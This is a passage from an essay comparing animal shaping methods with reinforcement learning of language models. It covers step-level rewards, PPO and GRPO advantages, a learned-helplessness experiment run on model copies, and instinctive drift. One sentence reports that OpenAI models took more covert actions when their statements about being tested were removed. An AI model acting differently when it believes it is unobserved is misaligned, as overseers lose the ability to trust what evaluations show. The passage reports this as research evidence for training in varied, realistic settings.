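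Marking may therefore help a language model more than it helps a dog that gets its food a second after the click. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that self-distillation, which gives feedback on each token, can match reinforcement learning with 10 to 100 times less compute. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that checking the steps as well as the answer improved accuracy and made models less likely to reach a right answer by wrong reasoning. But their program had access to every correct step. In the star-graph experiments, the student learned nothing from stronger models' step scores.

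### Correcting a model at the point of error

The third idea comes from what trainers do after an animal makes a mistake. When a rat chooses the wrong door, the trainer shows it the food behind the other door and immediately repeats the trial. With a language model, a person would find the point where the reasoning went wrong, pick a better continuation from those the model was likely to produce, and have the model try again.

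Zhang, Lu and colleagues provide indirect support in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). They gave the same unfinished answer to a 4-billion-parameter model and a copy of it that had been trained with reinforcement learning. Wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, a program used the trained copy's token. Everywhere else, it sampled from the original model. They tested this method on 120 AIME problems.

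| How the program wrote the answer | Correct per attempt |
|---|---|
| Original model alone | 10.0% |
| Original model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Original model's top choice wherever the two differed, after the same opening | 14.7% |
| Trained model's top choice wherever the two differed | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but these produced 90% of the improvement, so a correction in the right place can change the rest of an answer. But the answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, and 4% of that is roughly 250 choices per answer, far too many for a person to correct by hand. The experiment also changed how the program wrote answers without training the original model, and it needed a trained model to supply the better choices. SAGE and Scaf-GRPO, which retry failed problems with a hint, are closer to what the neuroscientist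 had in mind.

### Learning too little or too much from a cue

The fourth and fifth ideas concern what a learner takes to be the cue. A dog trained in a park may sit only in the park, so trainers vary the place, the person and the distractions. A dog may also sit at any spoken word, so trainers mix in similar words at which the dog should not sit.

Both pieces of advice transfer well. OpenAI's models took more covert actions when researchers removed the models' statements about being tested, which is a good reason to train and test in varied, realistic situations. The neuroscientist adds that contrasting cases should come before the response is too well learned. This applies especially to group-relative training, which can't bring the answers back once a model declines every question.

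Varied training has limits. Sun and colleagues trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The models could handle somewhat harder versions of what they had practiced and combine skills they had learned separately, such as simulating a rotating ball and simulating a rotating box. They did much worse when a problem needed a different kind of solution, for example when a special starting position made the ball repeat the same path forever.

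The sixth idea is to keep training after release, because a puppy that has learned not to jump up will start again if nobody enforces the rule. A model with fixed parameters can't lose a behavior this way, but it can lose one when the developer trains it on something else. The developer therefore needs to repeat old tests after new training, but doesn't need to keep rewarding the behavior between training runs.

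For models that do learn from individual users, the neuroscientist suggests dividing each adjustable parameter into three parts. One would stay fixed after release, one would hold quick changes that soon fade, and one would hold slow changes that last. The design is reasonable, but few developers have such models, and the neuroscientist offers no test of it.

### Writing the behavior in, or asking for it

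*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls reinforcement learning behaviorist in its formal structure and argues that behaviorism can't explain how people acquire language. Language models learn language mainly by predicting text. *The New Associationism* (2026) compares this to classical conditioning, in which an animal learns which events tend to follow others, and reinforcement learning to reward-based conditioning. Shaping and prompting therefore correspond to only part of how a language model learns.

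The largest practical difference is that example answers change a model directly. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used very few examples. In each of three rounds, they chose ten problems the model solved only after dozens of attempts and ten it had not solved in 256 attempts. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems, then trained it with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

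When they did this with five models, the share of test problems that a model could solve within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. They also selected the practice problems by difficulty, so the 60 or so solutions may not account for the whole increase.

A trainer can strengthen a behavior only after the animal performs it, but a language model can learn a behavior it has never produced by training on example answers. The advice to start close to what the learner already does still applies, since several capable models got worse when they were trained to copy unfamiliar solutions.

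A developer can also start by asking a language model for the behavior in words. Dog trainers usually teach the movement first and add the word later, because the word means nothing to the dog at the start. Asking often makes shaping unnecessary for something the model can do but rarely does, such as listing the weak points of its own program. Instructions are less useful when the model lacks the skill, and they sometimes fail even when it has the skill. Granite, for example, almost never wrote "I don't know" when told to do so if uncertain. If a model withholds a behavior even when asked, the developer still has no instance of it to reward.

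An instruction is a prompt in the animal trainer's sense, so the lessons about fading still apply. The developer has to check that the behavior occurs without the instruction.

### Sampling without training, and going back

Testing an animal changes it. If a trainer gives a dog 200 unrewarded chances to open a drawer to measure its base rate, the dog will probably have lost interest by the end. If the trainer rewards the successes, the dog will learn during the test. Tong and colleagues give this lack of separation between training and testing as one reason many methods for training artificial learners don't work on animals. The trainer also sees only the animal's successes and failures, not what it has learned.

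Animal trainers and language model developers both need to choose a criterion the learner can sometimes meet. Trainers have to estimate whether an animal can meet it by eye or from a few recent responses, as in a percentile schedule. Developers can measure this directly, because they can sample a model as often as the budget allows without changing it. Cai and colleagues gave each model up to 256 attempts at every problem, three times over, and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. They classed a problem as easy if the first attempt succeeded, and as at the edge of the model's ability if the first success came between the 33rd and 256th attempts.

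Developers can save a model and return to the saved version if training goes wrong, losing only the computing time. They therefore have less reason to take very cautious steps than an animal trainer, whose horse may need weeks to recover from panicking in a trailer. Developers can even try several step sizes on separate copies and keep the best result.

Going back to an earlier copy of the model helps only if the developer notices the damage, and ordinary tests may not show it. In some of Schulz's comparisons, the copy that scored lower at the start of a new task learned it faster, so a developer who chose by starting score would have kept the slower learner.

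### What a failure does to the learner

An unrewarded trial weakens an animal's behavior a little, and many in a row can end it. In standard GRPO, a group of rollouts that all fail produces no update from the reward, so a long wait for reward, like the one in the Manufactoria experiment, doesn't weaken the model's behavior in this way.

The difference depends on the algorithm. PPO, an older method than GRPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and compares the actual reward with that prediction. In simplified form,

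advantage = reward − predicted reward

Suppose the second network predicts 0.3 and all eight rollouts fail. Each has an advantage of −0.3, so the update makes all eight less likely. The effect fades as the prediction falls toward zero. This pattern is closer to extinction in animals, where a missing reward matters most when the animal expects it. Tong and colleagues' simulated student also learned by prediction, which caused its extinction waves. So a developer who uses a learned prediction can't assume that a long wait for reward is harmless.

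Failures also affect training in GRPO when a group contains a success. With one correct answer in eight, each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.38. Suppose five of the wrong answers include a careful check of the arithmetic and the correct one doesn't. The update then discourages checking, with a combined advantage of about −1.9, even if the checks had nothing to do with the errors. Such accidents tend to cancel out over many groups, but when successes are rare there may be few groups that contain one.

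Some training recipes also penalize the model for moving away from its original version. That penalty applies even when every rollout fails, so during a long run of failures it can slowly pull the model back toward that version. The result would look like extinction, although the failures would not have caused it.

Going back to easier tasks gives an animal the successes it needs to stay willing to work. It is also good advice for training language models, but there the reason is that a model learns nothing from a task it always fails.

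Withholding a reward can make an animal try something new, as Hou the dolphin may have done, and trainers use this to get new behavior they can reward. The technique doesn't transfer to language models, because a model isn't pushed to vary its behavior when all its rollouts fail.

### Appetite, fatigue and fear

Trainers work with hungry animals, use small treats and stop before the animal is full or tired. None of this has an established counterpart in language model training. A model's reward is a number in a formula, and the ten-thousandth is used in the same way as the first, so a developer has no reason to keep sessions short or end them on a success. A model does stop learning from rewards once every rollout earns one, but developers can solve that by using harder tasks.

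Bad experiences can harm an animal's later learning. Schulz describes a 1967 experiment in which Seligman and Maier gave electric shocks to pairs of dogs. One dog in each pair could switch a shock off by pushing a panel with its head. The other dog received the same number of shocks, of the same length, but could not stop them. The next day, the dogs could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks learned to jump as well as dogs that had never been shocked, but most of their partners did not learn to do so. Seligman and Maier called this learned helplessness.

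Schulz repeated the design with rewards instead of shocks, using identical copies of a small language model. Using identical copies avoids an old weakness of the animal version, in which the two members of a pair differ from the start. The copies played a text game with two choices. The first copy earned a reward 90% of the time if it answered B and then A, and 10% otherwise. The second copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both then learned a new game.

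The copies whose answers had determined their rewards learned the new game faster in all eight pairs. The copies with uncontrollable rewards learned about as fast as baseline copies that had received no rewards from the first game. Schulz therefore found a benefit from control but little or no harm from lacking it, which is the opposite of the pattern in the dogs.

Part of the benefit came from practice, because the copies with control had repeated the rewarded answers thousands of times. In a second experiment, Schulz removed this difference by writing the answers in advance. Both copies in each pair trained on the same text and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards always followed B and then A. That copy again learned a new task faster, in all 16 pairs.

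These results give developers no reason to shield a model from failure as a trainer would shield a frightened dog, but they support trainers' advice that a reward should depend on what the learner did. Schulz hypothesizes that a grader whose scores are partly random might slow a model's later learning as well as its current learning. The experiments used models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, simple button games, and a rule that the models had learned before the rewards began.

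### Drifting back to instinct

Animals and language models both have tendencies before shaping begins. Keller and Marian Breland trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species commercially, and *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes failures in that work. They trained pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, and at first the pigs did this quickly. Over weeks or months, the pigs began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with their snouts, toss them in the air and drop them again. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and did not earn enough food in a day.

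A raccoon that had to put two coins in a box rubbed them together instead, sometimes for minutes. Chickens were supposed to peck a plastic capsule off a slide, but about a fifth of them pulled it into the cage and hammered it on the floor.

In each case, the animal had begun to treat the object much as its species treats food. Breland and Breland called this instinctive drift. The drift delayed or prevented the reward, and it got worse when the animals were hungrier. They concluded that trainers had been wrong to assume that an animal is a blank slate and can learn any response to any signal about equally well.

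The paper upset some colleagues. Marian Breland Bailey later recalled, on a CattleDog Publishing page, that critics, and at first Skinner, thought the couple were abandoning behavior analysis. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) considered the drift closer to Pavlov's conditioning than to learning from rewards. On that view, the coin had become a signal for food, so the pig rooted at it, much as pigeons peck at a key that lights up before grain arrives.

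Like animals, language models start reward training with strong habits, which they get from pretraining. These habits largely determine what reward can easily strengthen. Qwen already checked its work and Llama seldom did, so the same training helped Qwen far more. The pigs' drift has no clear parallel in language models. The pigs strayed further from the task even though they got less food as a result, but when rollouts that show a language model's habit earn less reward than the others, the update makes that habit less likely. A language model can still settle into a bad habit during training, usually because the habit earns reward or because the alternatives are too rare to sample.

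A trainer should know the species, and a developer should know the model, but a developer can find out by sampling.

### Does reinforcement create new abilities?

If pretraining supplies the repertoire, reinforcement may only select from it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models trained by reinforcement beat the originals with one attempt, but the originals caught up and then solved more problems when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

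Yue and colleagues read the original model's answers to 25 of the hardest elementary problems it had solved, and found at least one with correct reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain its success. They concluded that reinforcement makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, but also causes it to lose some others. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could add new ones.

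The Manufactoria experiment suggests the opposite, since Sun and colleagues' model went from solving none of the puzzles to solving nearly all of them. For a single puzzle, 128 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%, but the true rate was probably far lower, because complete solutions remained extremely rare even after training with partial credit. Cai and colleagues' models also solved more problems within 256 attempts, although a teacher's solutions helped.

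Zhang, Neubig and Yue offer the best explanation of the conflict. They pretrained models on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement at different levels of difficulty.

- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement improved the first attempt but not the share solved within 128 attempts, whatever problems it used.
- Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models sometimes solved, raised the share solved within 128 attempts on harder problems, by up to 42 percentage points.
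- When the practice problems were too easy or much too hard, these gains disappeared.

Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, so their models had little opportunity to show new abilities. Manufactoria's language was new to every model. The controlled models had only 100 million parameters and worked on artificial problems, so the exact limits won't carry over to larger models. The pattern still fits both sets of results.

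Some of the disagreement is about what the word "new" means. The models that learned to solve longer problems combined operations they already knew, and a dog that learns to open a locker also uses movements it could already make. Trainers have always built behaviors this way. Skinner's pigeon could already swing its head and strike with its beak before it learned to bowl. It is still reasonable to call a combination of old parts new if it was so rare that nobody would ever have seen it.
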